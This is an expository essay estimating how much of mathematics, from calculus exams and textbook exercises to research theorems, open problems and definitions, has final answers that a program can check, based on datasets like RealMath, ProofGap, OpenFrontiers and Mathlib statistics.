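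One of the published sample questions combines a proof with a final answer. The student must show that f(x) = x² satisfies the hypotheses of the mean value theorem on the interval from 0 to 4, and then find the point c that the theorem guarantees. The average slope over the interval is 16/4 = 4 and the slope at c is 2c, so c = 2. A program can mark this value but not the proof.

Exams may be more checkable than the exercises students do during the term. Tallman and colleagues note that instructors may use more conceptual tasks in teaching than in exams, and that departments are under pressure to keep failure rates down. They also found that instructors' impressions of their own exams are unreliable. When asked how often they required students to explain their thinking on exams, 68% of the instructors in the sample chose one of the top three points on a six-point scale, but only 3% of the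 questions on their final exams required an explanation.

In another large study, *Analysing the reasoning required by textbook tasks*, O'Sullivan, Breen and O'Shea classified 7,635 tasks on differential calculus and on patterns, sequences and series in Irish school textbooks. They found that 92% required only what the education researcher Johan Lithner calls "imitative" reasoning, which means recalling a fact or following a familiar procedure. This figure isn't the share of tasks with checkable answers, because students can imitate proofs too. Somebody who has just seen a proof by induction that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 can prove the formula for the sum of the squares in much the same way, but an answer checker couldn't mark that proof. Tallman and colleagues also tried Lithner's categories but couldn't apply them reliably without knowing what the students had already practised.

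A first course in linear algebra mixes calculation and proof more evenly. A student might find the eigenvalues of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are 1 and 3, and then prove that every real symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues. Other exercises ask for a basis, a minimal set of vectors that can be combined to give every vector in a given space. These exercises have infinitely many right answers. For the vectors whose three coordinates add up to zero, (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) form a basis, and so do (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). A short program could check either answer. The 50–80% in the table is for the usual syllabus of a course that scientists and engineers also take. The share could easily be lower in a course for mathematics students.

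### Where proof takes over

Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, give a count for more advanced university courses. They collected 2,118 mathematics textbooks to make training data for language models and set 64 aside for testing. From those 64 they selected 300 exercises written by the textbooks' own authors, 50 in each of six subjects. A language model labelled the type of task, and a mathematician with a PhD reviewed the selection. The 300 exercises include 227 proofs, 50 calculations, 18 constructions and 5 explanations. The checkable share is therefore about 17%, or 23% if a program could test every construction.

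| Subject | Proofs | Other exercises | Highest possible checkable share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract algebra | 46 | 4 | 8% |
| Differential geometry | 43 | 7 | 14% |
| Topology | 42 | 8 | 16% |
| Discrete mathematics | 39 | 11 | 22% |
| Mathematical analysis | 29 | 21 | 42% |
| Probability theory | 28 | 22 | 44% |

The last column counts every exercise that isn't a proof as checkable, because the breakdown by subject doesn't separate calculations from constructions and explanations. The percentages are also imprecise. With only 50 exercises, an observed 42% could reflect a true figure from about 30% to 55%, and the uncertainty is larger still because each subject's exercises come from only 10 to 12 books.

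A more serious problem is that the selection favours proofs. Fang and colleagues kept only exercises whose printed solution had at least 200 characters, which excludes many calculations. For example, *Abstract Algebra* by Dummit and Foote, a standard graduate textbook, asks for the order of each element of ℤ/12ℤ. The elements are the hours on a 12-hour clock, and the order of an hour is how many times it must be added to itself, starting from zero, to get back to zero. The complete answer, starting from 0, is 1, 12, 6, 4, 3, 12, 2, 12, 3, 4, 6, 12, which takes fewer than 50 characters.

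It is hard to say how much this matters. The first round of filtering reduced 5,058 exercises to 4,316. Even if all 742 rejected exercises were calculations, along with 17% of the rest, the overall share of calculations would rise only to 29%. But 5,058 exercises from 64 books is an average of just 79 per book, while Dummit and Foote's book alone has 1,966. The other books may have few exercises, but more likely many exercises were dropped before the first filter, and nobody has reported how many of those were calculations. The wide ranges at the top of the section allow for this.

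The contrast between subjects is more reliable than the individual figures, since the same filters applied to all six. It is also plausible, because analysis is the rigorous theory behind calculus, and its exercises still include limits, series and integrals to evaluate. But courses called "analysis" differ a great deal. *ProofGap* (2026) takes 3,015 exercises from Demidovich's problem book in mathematical analysis, and 1,260 of them (42%) are about differentiating or integrating functions of one variable. Such a problem book probably has a much higher checkable share than a textbook that develops the theory from axioms.

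*ProofGap* also indicates how much of a solution a final answer leaves out. It divides each written solution into small steps that somebody could prove separately in a proof assistant. An exercise has 8.66 such steps on average, with a median of 7.

An exercise that asks for a proof can come just a few lines after one with a final answer. The exercise about ℤ/12ℤ is number 11 in the first section of Dummit and Foote's first chapter, and number 15 asks for a proof that the inverse of a product a₁a₂⋯aₙ is the product of the inverses in reverse order.

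### When the wording hides an answer

Some exercises ask for a proof only because the author chose to reveal the answer. In *Lean-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) are translating all of Dummit and Foote's exercises into Lean. One exercise asks the student to prove that the symmetry group of the roots of x⁵ + 15x + 12 is F₂₀, a group of 20 elements. Dummit and Foote could have asked which group it is instead. That question has a single answer, but it isn't very hard to guess, because only five groups are possible for a polynomial of degree 5 that doesn't factor over the rational numbers.

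In another exercise, the student must show that multiplication in GL₂(𝔽₂) depends on the order of the factors. GL₂(𝔽₂) is the group of invertible 2 × 2 matrices whose entries are 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. One pair of matrices that don't commute is enough for a proof. If A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and B has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), then AB has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), while BA has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). Although the exercise is a proof problem, the student can give this pair as a final answer that a machine can check.

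Part of the fall in the checkable share comes from the way authors phrase exercises, and rewording them could reverse some of it, but not most. The exercise on inverses of products has no hidden number or example, and neither do most exercises that ask for a general statement about all groups or all topological spaces.

The checkable share also depends on whether we count exercises or the results they require. Suppose a section contains three proofs and the ℤ/12ℤ exercise, which requires twelve numbers. The share is 25% if we count exercises (1 of 4) and 80% if we count results (12 of 15). Counting the parts of a calculus exam separately also raises the share when the instructor divides calculations into more parts than proofs.

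### Datasets that exclude one kind of exercise

Most collections of textbook problems for language models are a poor source of further counts, because their compilers decided in advance which kind of exercise to keep. *ProofNet* (2023), a collection for testing formal proof, excludes exercises that require computing an unknown quantity, so its checkable share is zero by design. CollegeMath keeps only questions with short answers. Fang and colleagues give its size as 4,099 questions from nine textbooks, and *ProofNet*'s as 371 problems. Combining the two would give a checkable share of 92%, but only because CollegeMath is larger.

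Newer collections have the same limitation. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) takes 200 problems from undergraduate exams and textbooks, and another 45 from doctoral qualifying exams, graduate textbooks and a student contest. All 245 require a written proof, because the purpose is to test proof writing. The collection confirms that advanced courses have plenty of proof problems, but it doesn't show how many calculation problems its compilers left out.

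*FormaRL* (2025) introduces a collection of proof problems from 14 undergraduate textbooks. A language model extracted lemmas and theorems from the chapters as well as exercises, so the collection mixes results proved in the text with problems left to the student. *CAM-Bench* (2026) starts from exercises in computational and applied mathematics and rewrites them as self-contained statements for Lean. It omits exercises whose missing background can't be recovered from the book. This favours exercises with a clean statement, but it isn't clear whether those are more often proofs or calculations in the original.

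Translation into Lean can also unintentionally turn a calculation into a proof. When Lee and colleagues gave the ℤ/12ℤ exercise to the language model GPT-5, it wrote a theorem stating that 0 has order 1, 1 has order 12, 2 has order 6, and so on. The solver only has to prove the values the model supplied. Several older collections also put the answer in the theorem, so readers can't tell from the number of theorems how many of the original exercises asked for a proof.

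For *Lean-GAP*, Lee and colleagues replaced the twelve values with blanks. But a solver can then define the answer for each element as "the order of that element", and Lean accepts the proof at once even though the solver has calculated nothing. The team therefore wrote a separate program to check that the submitted answers meet the requirements of the exercise before Lean checks the proof. This program works much like an answer checker, so the formal version of this exercise needs both answer checking and proof checking.

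### The rest of the book

The checkable share of a whole textbook is usually lower than that of its exercises. The body of an advanced text consists mostly of definitions, theorems, proofs and examples, and its final answers are mainly in the worked examples. A calculus book has many more of these than a topology book.

For their main collection, Fang and colleagues made 380,292 questions from the bodies of their textbooks, and 79% of the questions ask for a proof. That percentage mostly reflects their aim of collecting proofs, so it is a poor measure of how often textbook exercises ask for one. Nearly half of the questions also have no direct counterpart in print, because a language model created them from steps that the textbook proofs had skipped.

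Some of the questions taken from the body require almost no work. Diestel's *Graph Theory* defines a tree-decomposition, a way of dividing a network into overlapping groups of vertices called bags. The definition requires that the bags together contain every vertex. One question in the collection asks for a proof that each vertex in a given set lies in some bag, which only restates that requirement. It counts as one proof question, as does a question about a substantial theorem that draws on several chapters.

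School textbooks, by contrast, state many facts without proving them. In the 20 books that Thompson and colleagues examined, the lessons justified about half of the properties they stated. About 30% of the properties had a general argument, and another 20% had an argument for one specific case.

The body of a textbook can prove a result while an exercise on the same material requires only a number. Diestel's book explains that adding up the degrees of all the vertices (the number of edges at each one) counts every edge twice, then proves that the number of vertices with odd degree is always even. An exercise could ask how many edges a network has if it has 10 vertices, each of degree 3. The answer is 15, and finding it takes only the counting rule. The proposition about odd degrees has no numerical answer, and a student could answer a page of edge-counting questions correctly without knowing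 how to prove it.

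## Theorems and open problems in research papers

Final answers are rarer in research papers than in most textbooks. The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who recorded how many theorems were left after each step of turning papers into questions. Their figures imply that 2 to 3% of theorems have a final answer that a machine can check. The true share is more likely to be higher than lower, because they checked for theorems their method had wrongly accepted but not for ones it had wrongly rejected.

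### From 3,922 papers to 280 questions

Zhang and colleagues started with 4,000 mathematics papers posted between May and September 2022 on arXiv, a public server where mathematicians share papers, usually before journal publication. They obtained usable source files for 3,922 papers and extracted 14,747 theorems. They used OpenAI's language model o3-mini to judge whether each theorem had a single exact answer. They then used a model to turn the accepted theorems into question-and-answer pairs and removed the pairs that looked trivial.

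| Stage | Number left | Share of theorems | Per 100 papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theorems extracted | 14,747 | 100% | 376 |
| Judged to have a single exact answer | 407 | 2.8% | 10.4 |
| Turned into question-answer pairs | 401 | 2.7% | 10.2 |
| Left after removing trivial questions | 280 | 1.9% | 7.1 |

The full collection has 633 questions from a little over 9,000 papers, or about 7 per 100. That total includes the 2022 papers, so the better comparison is with the rest, from December 2024 to March 2025. Those roughly 5,000 papers supplied about 370 questions, again a little over 7 per 100. The method therefore gives much the same rate on different papers, but the rate could still be wrong, since the same model presumably applied the same instructions both times and would have made the same mistakes.

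### Why the true share may be higher

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the finished questions by hand and removed 35, or 5.2%, because the answer wasn't unique, which implies a total of 668 before the review. They report no such review of the theorems that o3-mini rejected. In the 2022 sample, o3-mini rejected 14,340 theorems, about 35 for every one it accepted, so even a low error rate among the rejections would considerably raise the share of theorems with a final answer. If 1% of the rejections were wrong, another 143 theorems would have a final answer and the share would rise from 2.8% to 3.7%. At 5%, it would rise to 7.6%.

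Errors of this kind are likely, because the instructions tell the model to be very strict and to reject a theorem if there is any ambiguity. The instructions also require results to be at least at graduate level, which is unrelated to whether a result has a final answer.

The ban on inequalities probably excludes the most theorems that do have a final answer. Mantel's theorem, proved in 1907, is about networks in which no three points are all joined to one another. For even n, a paper might state that the maximum number of links among n points in such a network is n²/4, which passes because the instructions accept exact maximum values. If the paper instead states the same theorem as "there are at most n²/4 links, and some network has exactly that many", o3-mini is supposed to reject it because it contains an inequality.

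Statements about growth have the same problem. By the prime number theorem, the number of primes up to x, multiplied by log x and divided by x, tends to 1. The instructions allow limits, so this version has the answer 1. Many authors instead state a version with an error term in big-O notation. The instructions exclude that version, even though it implies the limit.

Many of the excluded inequalities can't be reworded to have a final answer, because the bound isn't the best possible or contains a constant that the author never works out. Nobody has counted how many of the excluded bounds are the best possible.

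The 1.9% is also too low as a measure of how many theorems have a final answer, because it excludes trivial questions. This filter removed 121 of the 401 pairs, or 30%. Some had answers that were easy to guess, and others had answers that were obvious from the earlier part of the paper, which a model sees when it takes the test. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many pairs they removed for each reason. Introductions often announce the main result, which makes the question useless as a test, but the theorem still has a final answer. The 2.8% is therefore the better starting point for counting theorems with an answer, and the 1.9% is a cautious estimate of how many give a question worth asking.

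### Why it may be lower

The hand review found few bad questions. If the same 5.2% of the 407 accepted theorems had no unique answer, the share would fall only from 2.8% to 2.6%. A bigger concern is that some questions cover very little of the theorem. The instructions allow the nearly empty questions described earlier, whose answer is 0 or 1. A theorem with several parts can also count as checkable when only one part gives a number.

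Another reason is that Zhang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o, rather than an answer-checking program, compare each submission with the stored answer. This let them keep answers that a program would struggle to compare. One question, from a smaller collection they made from computer science papers, is about how fast errors become rarer as messages get longer. The answer is a formula that involves maximizing over all probability distributions on a set of symbols, using a function defined in the paper. A solver could write a correct answer in a very different form, and ordinary algebra software couldn't reliably confirm that the two were equal.

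These problems might remove a quarter of the accepted theorems, or perhaps half. Wrongly rejected theorems could more than double the number.

### What counts as a theorem

The count also depends on how authors mark up their papers. Most mathematicians write in LaTeX, where commands mark the beginning and end of each theorem. Authors choose the names of these commands, so one paper may use "theorem" and another "thm". Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they recognized theorems. If their program missed some of the names, the number of questions per 100 papers would be too low, but the checkable share of theorems would hardly change, because the missing theorems would be absent from both the numerator and the denominator.

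Counting lemmas would make a bigger difference. The program probably left out most lemmas, propositions and corollaries, since the average was 3.8 theorems per paper and a research paper usually has many more numbered statements than that. The invented paper used earlier had 12 lemmas and 3 theorems. If that ratio were typical and no lemma had a final answer, the share with a final answer would fall from 2.8% of theorems to less than 0.6% of theorems and lemmas together. Some lemmas compute an exact quantity, so the real figure would be somewhat higher.

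Final answers also appear outside theorems. An applied paper may derive a formula in the running text or report computed values in a table. The method misses these, so it undercounts the final answers per paper, perhaps by a lot in fields where authors state few formal theorems.

### Questions from abstracts

ArXivMath, MathArena's collection of research questions, gives a rough idea of how often a paper's main result has a final answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that each month, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview goes through the abstracts of the previous month's papers and writes a question if an abstract supports one with a single answer that a program can check. This gives about 200 candidates a month, and about 30 are left after automated filtering and human review. The collection has 103 questions, which EvalScope, a tool for testing language models, divides into sets for December,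 January, February and March.

MathArena gives the number of papers it draws on each month only as "thousands". If that means 3,000 to 6,000, and each candidate comes from a different abstract, then 3 to 7% of abstracts give a candidate and 0.5 to 1% give a question that is kept in the end. Zhang and colleagues' method found 10 theorems with an answer per 100 papers. Abstracts should yield fewer, since they leave out most of a paper's theorems.

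The 0.5 to 1% figure underestimates the checkable share, because several of the filters have little to do with whether a result has a final answer. MathArena drops papers that mention using AI in the research, and it checks that the authors have published in the area before. It also drops questions that can't be understood without the paper, and human reviewers remove any question they have doubts about.

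One of the filters probably removes some of the most important results. Gemini reads the full paper and discards a question if the answer could reasonably be inferred from earlier work that the paper cites. This is sensible in a test, because a model might otherwise just repeat a conjectured value. But the filter will often discard questions from papers that prove well-known conjectures, because the answer was in print before the proof.

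Even the 3 to 7% may depend as much on how selective Gemini is as on the mathematics. MathArena uses a similar process to build BrokenArXiv, a collection of false statements that tests whether models will offer proofs of them. Gemini takes a true statement from an abstract and changes it into a plausible one that contradicts it. Nearly every abstract that announces a theorem contains a statement that could be contradicted, yet this process gives only about 300 candidates a month. If Gemini skips so many abstracts here, it probably also skips some that have a usable final answer. The comparison isn't exact, because plausible false statements can be hard to write.

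Other collections drawn from recent papers are less helpful for estimating the share. *LiveMathematicianBench*, last updated in March 2026, uses multiple-choice questions to test whether models understand new theorems. A program can mark these easily, but a question writer can invent wrong options for almost any theorem. For the theorem that Γ is less than 1/2, the options might be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and "no such bound exists". Counting these questions would bring the checkable share close to 100%, just as counting yes/no questions would. MathArena lists *EternalMath* among the collections of final-answer questions from arXiv papers, which makes it similar to ArXivMath, but it doesn't supply another estimate of the share.

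### Differences between fields

Combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging finite objects, supplies more of these questions than any other field. Zhang and colleagues looked at the subject labels of the papers behind their 2022 questions, where a paper can have several labels:

| Field | Percentage |
| --- | --- |
| Combinatorics | 28.9% |
| Number theory | 10.2% |
| Information theory | 7.2% |
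| Algebraic geometry | 5.2% |
| Group theory | 3.2% |
| Functional analysis | 2.9% |
| Partial differential equations | 1.1% |
| Representation theory | 1.4% |

Elsewhere in the paper, they put number theory above 20% as well, which doesn't agree with these figures.

The percentages are probably shares of all labels, not of all questions. The percentages for the 20 most common fields add up to only 92%, whereas shares of questions with several labels each would normally add up to well over 100%. All 20 percentages are consistent with a total of 443 labels, 128 of them for combinatorics. If so, nearly half of the 280 questions come from papers labelled as combinatorics.

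According to Zhang and colleagues, combinatorics and number theory are well represented because these fields have many papers, the papers contain more theorems on average, and more of the theorems have a fixed answer. Combinatorics also makes up a larger share of the remaining theorems after each stage of filtering, which supports the last reason.

Without the number of theorems in each field, we can't calculate each field's checkable share. If combinatorics papers contained 15% of the extracted theorems, then about 6% of their theorems became usable questions, compared with about 1.2% in all other fields. The 15% is a guess, but the gap would still be large at 10% or 20%.

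Partial differential equations are at the other extreme, with only about 5 of the 443 labels despite being one of the largest fields on arXiv. Researchers in this field often prove that an equation has a solution, that the solution is smooth, or that some quantity stays below a bound, and most such theorems have no final answer. Analysis had many more calculations than abstract algebra in textbooks, where students evaluate integrals by known methods. That difference seems to disappear in research, where analysts are more likely to prove estimates.

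Half of the 111 questions in the computer science collection come from papers labelled as information theory. Theorems in that field often give the exact maximum rate at which a channel can carry information, and that rate makes a good final answer.

The selection of papers may also have affected the mix. Mathematicians post thousands of papers a month, so 4,000 papers from five months must be only part of the total. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. If combinatorics was overrepresented, the 2.8% is too high for mathematics as a whole.

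### What open problems ask for

The theorems in papers are results that somebody managed to prove, and the questions mathematicians would like to settle may take a different form. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 12,151 records of open problems from 62 sources, including workshop reports, prize lists and a website devoted to the problems of Paul Erdős. Mathematics accounts for 93% of the records. Its largest field is number theory, with 2,867 records, followed by geometry and topology, with 2,371. The same problem can appear several times because the collection keeps records from different sources separate.

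They don't count how many of the problems ask for a value, a yes or no, or a proof. But they also prepared 200 of the mathematics problems as a test for language models and list all the titles. People or AI systems settled 110 of these in 2026, according to the solutions that Yao and colleagues found, and the other 90 are still open. Going by the titles, only about seven of the 200, or 3 to 4%, ask for a value or a list:

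- **Queens:** the exact maximum number of queens if each attacks at most one other
- **Triangles:** which triangles can be cut into congruent triangles only when the number of pieces is a square
- **Ramsey numbers:** the limit of a sequence that describes how many points force a one-coloured triangle when every pair of points has one of k colours
- **Polynomials:** the smallest possible value, or infimum, of the longest boundary of certain regions defined by a polynomial
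- **Sphere packing:** the exact exponential rate of a standard method for bounding the density of packed spheres
- **Quantum states:** in which dimensions a certain highly entangled state of seven particles exists
- **Unbiased bases:** the maximum number of "mutually unbiased" bases, a concept from quantum theory, in six complex dimensions

Only the last is among the 90 open problems. Like the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, it has few candidate answers. Mathematicians know three such bases and have ruled out more than seven, and most expect the answer to be three.

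Nearly all the other titles are yes/no questions or conjectures to prove or refute. These forms differ only in wording, since "Is every group sofic?" could be restated as the conjecture that every group is sofic. Yao and colleagues require a proof in Lean for every problem. For a yes/no question, the solver fills in "true" or "false" and proves the choice correct.

As in textbooks, the wording of a problem can hide the fact that it has a final answer. At least five more titles contain a conjectured exact value. One is the Erdős–Szekeres conjecture, which says that 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 points in the plane are needed to guarantee that some n of them are the corners of a convex polygon. If it is right, "How many points are needed?" has a final answer, but anyone can copy it from the conjecture. Including such problems would bring the share to about 6%.

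Yao and colleagues chose problems that could be stated precisely in Lean and drew heavily on a few lists, so the 200 problems aren't a random sample of the collection. For example, 40 of the 110 solved problems come from the Erdős website and 16 from the *Kourovka Notebook*, a long-running list of problems in group theory. The full collection includes 115 records from a list of unknown constants in optimization, which is likely to contain many questions about values. But those records are only about 1% of the total, and progress on such constants often means better bounds rather than exact values.

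An answer checker can mark an open value problem only after somebody has solved it. A witness can be checked without a stored answer, and witnesses are possible for many more of the open problems. According to Yao and colleagues, a single finite object could settle one direction of 38 of the 90 open problems, or 42%. One of these problems is whether there is a composite number n for which φ(n) divides n − 1, where φ(n) is the number of integers from 1 to n that share no factor with n except 1. A program could quickly check a proposed n if given its prime factors. Derrick Lehmer, who raised the question in 1932, suspected that no such n exists.

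Far fewer of the solved problems depended on a witness. Yao and colleagues directly verified the solutions to 85 of the 110, using a finite object for 10 and a Lean proof for the other 75. These proportions aren't strictly comparable with the 42%, because a Lean proof may itself contain a counterexample. Still, they suggest that a problem that could have a witness is often settled another way.

The results for language models are consistent with witnesses being easier to find than long proofs. Yao and colleagues tested seven models on 40 of the solved problems, with three hours for each attempt. Without internet access, no model solved more than seven problems. In these runs and others where models could search only material from before the solutions appeared, models succeeded 53 times, 44 of them on the same three problems. People had solved all three with short constructions. Of the 21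 problems that Yao and colleagues rated most important, models solved only one under these conditions, and only once. It was a conjecture about free groups that a finite object refutes.

AI systems have nevertheless helped solve many problems that don't call for a value. For 55 of the 110 solved problems, the published solutions credit an AI system with the key mathematics, and judging by their titles, only about three of those 55 call for a value or a list. The credits come from the people or companies that released the solutions, and Yao and colleagues haven't verified every proof themselves. None of this shows how the systems learned to produce such proofs.

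### A range for research theorems

A reasonable estimate is that 2 to 8% of research theorems have a final answer that a machine can check, counting every statement labeled "Theorem" in a paper. The lower end is close to the 1.9% that remained after Zhang and colleagues removed trivial questions. The upper end would be right if o3-mini wrongly rejected about one theorem in twenty, many of them exact bounds written as inequalities. The share seems more likely to be 3 or 4% than either extreme. It is probably near the top of the range or above it in combinatorics, and near the bottom or below it in partial differential equations.

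The share of papers with at least one theorem that has a final answer is larger, because most papers have several theorems. At 3.8 theorems per paper, if final answers were spread randomly among theorems, 2 to 8% of theorems would correspond to about 7 to 27% of papers. The true share is probably lower, because final answers cluster in certain fields and papers.

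## Definitions, conjectures and theory-building

*Theory-building* means making definitions, conjectures and general frameworks and finding links between fields, rather than settling a question that somebody has already stated. A theorem without a final answer still has a proof that is either valid or not, but a definition has no proof to check because it doesn't assert anything. A proof assistant can confirm that a definition is well-formed, but not that anybody should use it. Including theory-building therefore lowers the checkable share of mathematics. The size of the drop is hard to estimate because, although definitions are easy to count, it is difficult to measure how many hours mathematicians spend on them.

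### How many definitions there are

Ginev and Miller (2019) sorted 10.5 million paragraphs from 1.2 million arXiv papers by the LaTeX labels that the papers' authors gave them, such as "definition", "theorem" and "proof". SIGMathLing, which distributes the data, published the count for each label. The table leaves out minor labels, parts of a paper such as the abstract, and 2.1 million proofs, since each proof belongs to a result.

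| Label | Paragraphs | Share of the table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem, lemma, proposition or corollary | 3,874,135 | 69.2% |
| Definition | 686,717 | 12.3% |
| Remark | 639,038 | 11.4% |
| Example | 295,152 | 5.3% |
| Problem or question | 57,609 | 1.0% |
| Conjecture | 44,893 | 0.8% |

The papers contain between five and six results for every definition, and 29 theorems for every conjecture. For every theorem, there are two other results (lemmas, propositions or corollaries). If none of these other results has a final answer, the 2.8% of theorems that passed the *RealMath* filter make up about 0.9% of all results, or 0.8% of results and definitions together.

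These counts are a poor measure of effort. They include only the first paragraph under each label, so a one-line definition, a definition that took two years and a ten-page proof each count once. They also cover every field on arXiv, not just mathematics. They miss definitions in the running text and include ones that a paper only repeats from earlier work. The 12.3% could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of statements that are new definitions.

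Ginev and Miller also trained a model to predict the label from the text. It recognized proofs almost perfectly but consistently mistook conjectures for lemmas or theorems. This makes sense because a conjecture usually reads like a theorem, except that nobody has proved it. Whether a result is called a lemma or a theorem depends largely on how important the author thinks it is.

House style also has a big effect on these counts. The Stacks project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, has 1,717 definitions, 12,548 lemmas, 330 propositions and 214 theorems. Kerodon, an online textbook on higher category theory, lists 495 definitions, 201 lemmas, 1,170 propositions and 144 theorems in its *Statistics*. The Stacks project therefore has 13 definitions per 100 results, and Kerodon has 33. Kerodon also has more than two examples per definition, while the Stacks project has about one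 for every four definitions. Both works build up a theory from the beginning, so these ratios are not good evidence that Kerodon's author spent two and a half times as much of his effort on definitions.

### Definitions in Lean

Definitions seem far more common in Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026) gives about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions as of August, or roughly one definition for every two theorems. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) gives the same figures for September.

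But software generated many of these entries, as Rothgang notes, and many others record things that mathematicians never write down. One example, from Li, Peng and colleagues' *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026), is that the integers form a ring, meaning that they can be added, subtracted and multiplied by the usual rules. Mathematicians take this for granted, but Lean needs a separate entry for it. Kurgan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TheoremGraph*, searched arXiv papers for counterparts to 385,657 entries from Mathlib and other Lean projects. A language model confirmed a match for only 47,952, or 12%. The true share is probably higher, because some of the others are standard facts that research papers don't state, and the search considered only the closest candidate for each entry. Still, an entry in Lean is clearly a different unit from a definition in a paper.

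*O(1000) definitions for Annals* (Commelin, 2026), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, shows how much the two units can differ. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been saying that Mathlib was about 1,000 definitions short of covering modern mathematics. Johan Commelin pointed out that it already had 124,201 definitions. Buzzard's figure would therefore make Mathlib 99% complete, but Commelin's impression was that it was 10% complete or less.

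Buzzard based his figure on a survey of about 250 recent papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. His group listed the definitions that Mathlib lacked, and he posted about 100 that he thought would cover most of the journal's papers from this decade. He then allowed for another 100 from a second journal and two supporting definitions for each entry, which makes 600. Other members objected that some entries are whole theories. Robin Carlier said that one of them, K-theory for stable infinity-categories, would need at least a hundred intermediate definitions. Joseph Myers thought that 10,000 was a more likely total for all of mathematics, and possibly much too low, because the *Annals* publishes little in fields such as graph theory. Wikipedia's glossary of graph theory alone has 359 entries.

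Buzzard then changed his claim to 1,000 "key" definitions. He also argued that definitions should not all count equally, because hundreds of properties of whole numbers take one line to define and lead to no interesting theorems, while some of the definitions on his list would be major projects and would let mathematicians state important results. Even an important definition may be easier to write than to prove basic facts about. David Holmes reported that defining an abelian scheme, a central object in algebraic geometry, was very easy in Lean, but proving that its group operation is commutative was not.

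The number of times other entries use a definition is an imperfect measure of its value to mathematicians, because it also reflects what the software requires. Li and colleagues found that the second most used entry in Mathlib, with 69,580 uses, is the fact that everything equals itself. The Chinese remainder theorem, a basic tool of number theory, isn't in the top 100. Usage is still somewhat informative, since the real numbers and topological spaces are also among the most used entries.

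### What mathematicians ask each other

Mathematicians' questions give a different view of their work than finished papers do. In *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?*, Martin and Pease (2013) classified 100 group theory questions from MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians answer each other's questions.

| What the question asks for | Number of questions |
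| --- | --- |
| Whether, or when, a statement is true | 36 |
| What is known about some object or phenomenon | 28 |
| An example with certain properties | 14 |
| A formula or a way to compute something | 5 |
| A different proof of a known result | 5 |
| A reference | 4 |
| Help with something confusing | 3 |
| Motivation or background | 3 |
| Other | 2 |

Only the five questions about formulas and computation are likely to have a final answer, and some of those ask for a method. If a program could test every example, the checkable share would be at most 19%. Some of the 36 questions about whether a statement is true could also end with a counterexample. The sample is small, so the count of five could easily have been two or ten.

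Even 19% would be well above the share for research theorems, partly because MathOverflow's rules tell people to ask precise questions with a clear answer. Even so, 34 of the questions were open-ended requests for understanding. The rules may also help explain why Martin and Pease saw little discussion of new concepts and definitions, though they say mathematicians put considerable effort into these. The site is therefore a poor place to look for theory-building. It also doesn't measure hours of work, since answers typically contained facts the answerer already knew.

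### Three definitions of compactness

The history of compactness shows what mathematicians want from a definition. A continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, including the endpoints, always reaches a maximum. Without the endpoints it may not, since f(x) = x gets as close to 1 as you like but never reaches it. Around 1900, mathematicians wanted a similar guarantee for spaces whose points are curves or functions, for example to show that some curve maximizes or minimizes a given quantity. They needed to find the property of the closed interval that makes the theorem true.

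Several definitions do the job:

- **Limit points.** Every infinite set of points in the space has a limit point in the space, meaning a point with others from the set arbitrarily close to it. Maurice Fréchet used this definition in his thesis of 1906.
- **Sequences.** Every sequence of points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space.
- **Coverings.** Whenever a collection of open sets covers the space, finitely many of them already cover it. Pavel Alexandrov and Pavel Urysohn adopted this definition in the 1920s.

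The interval without its endpoints fails all three. The points 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approach 0, which isn't in the space, so they have no limit point there and no convergent subsequence. The interval fails the covering definition because the intervals from 1/n to 1, for every n, together cover the space, but any finite number of them leave a gap next to 0.

The three definitions are equivalent in every space with a notion of distance, but not always in more general spaces. One example is the space whose points are the functions that assign 0 or 1 to every real number x from 0 to 1, where a sequence of functions converges if its values at each x eventually stop changing. Let fₙ(x) be the nth binary digit of x. For any subsequence of these functions, there is a number x whose digits in the corresponding places alternate between 0 and 1, so the values at x never stop changing. No subsequence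 converges, so the space isn't compact under the sequence definition.

The space of functions above is compact under the covering definition, by Andrey Tychonoff's theorem from the 1930s. The theorem says that any product of compact spaces, even infinitely many, is compact in this sense. (A point of a product is a choice of one point from each space.) The space of functions is a product of two-point spaces, one for each x. Products are also a problem for the limit-point definition, because the product of just two spaces that satisfy it can fail to. Largely for such reasons, "compact" now usually means compact under the covering definition. Mathlib uses another definition and proves it equivalent to the covering one.

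No program could have given Fréchet's definition of compactness a useful score in 1906. The definition was consistent, it included the closed interval and excluded the open one, and it implied the theorem about maxima. A test based on spaces with a distance, which Fréchet introduced in the same thesis, would have given all three definitions the same score. There was no reference definition to compare his with, and using today's would mark his wrong, although it was good for most of the spaces people then studied.

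A program can check the evidence that later favoured the covering definition of compactness, such as the proof of Tychonoff's theorem. But somebody first had to think of asking about infinite products, and then judge that a good theorem about them mattered more than being able to work with sequences. That judgement depends on the purpose, and many analysts still use the sequence definition when it suits their problem.

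### Whether a conjecture is worth settling

Unlike a definition, a conjecture is true or false, so somebody may eventually settle it in a way that a machine can check. But mathematicians have to decide whether to work on it long before then. The Jacobian conjecture had been open for 87 years when Alpöge posted his counterexample. An invented conjecture, that no power of 2 begins with the digits 2026, is also false, because every string of digits that doesn't start with 0 begins some power of 2. A program could find such a power and check it in a moment, but nobody would care about the result, even though the verdict, "refuted", is the same as for the Jacobian conjecture.

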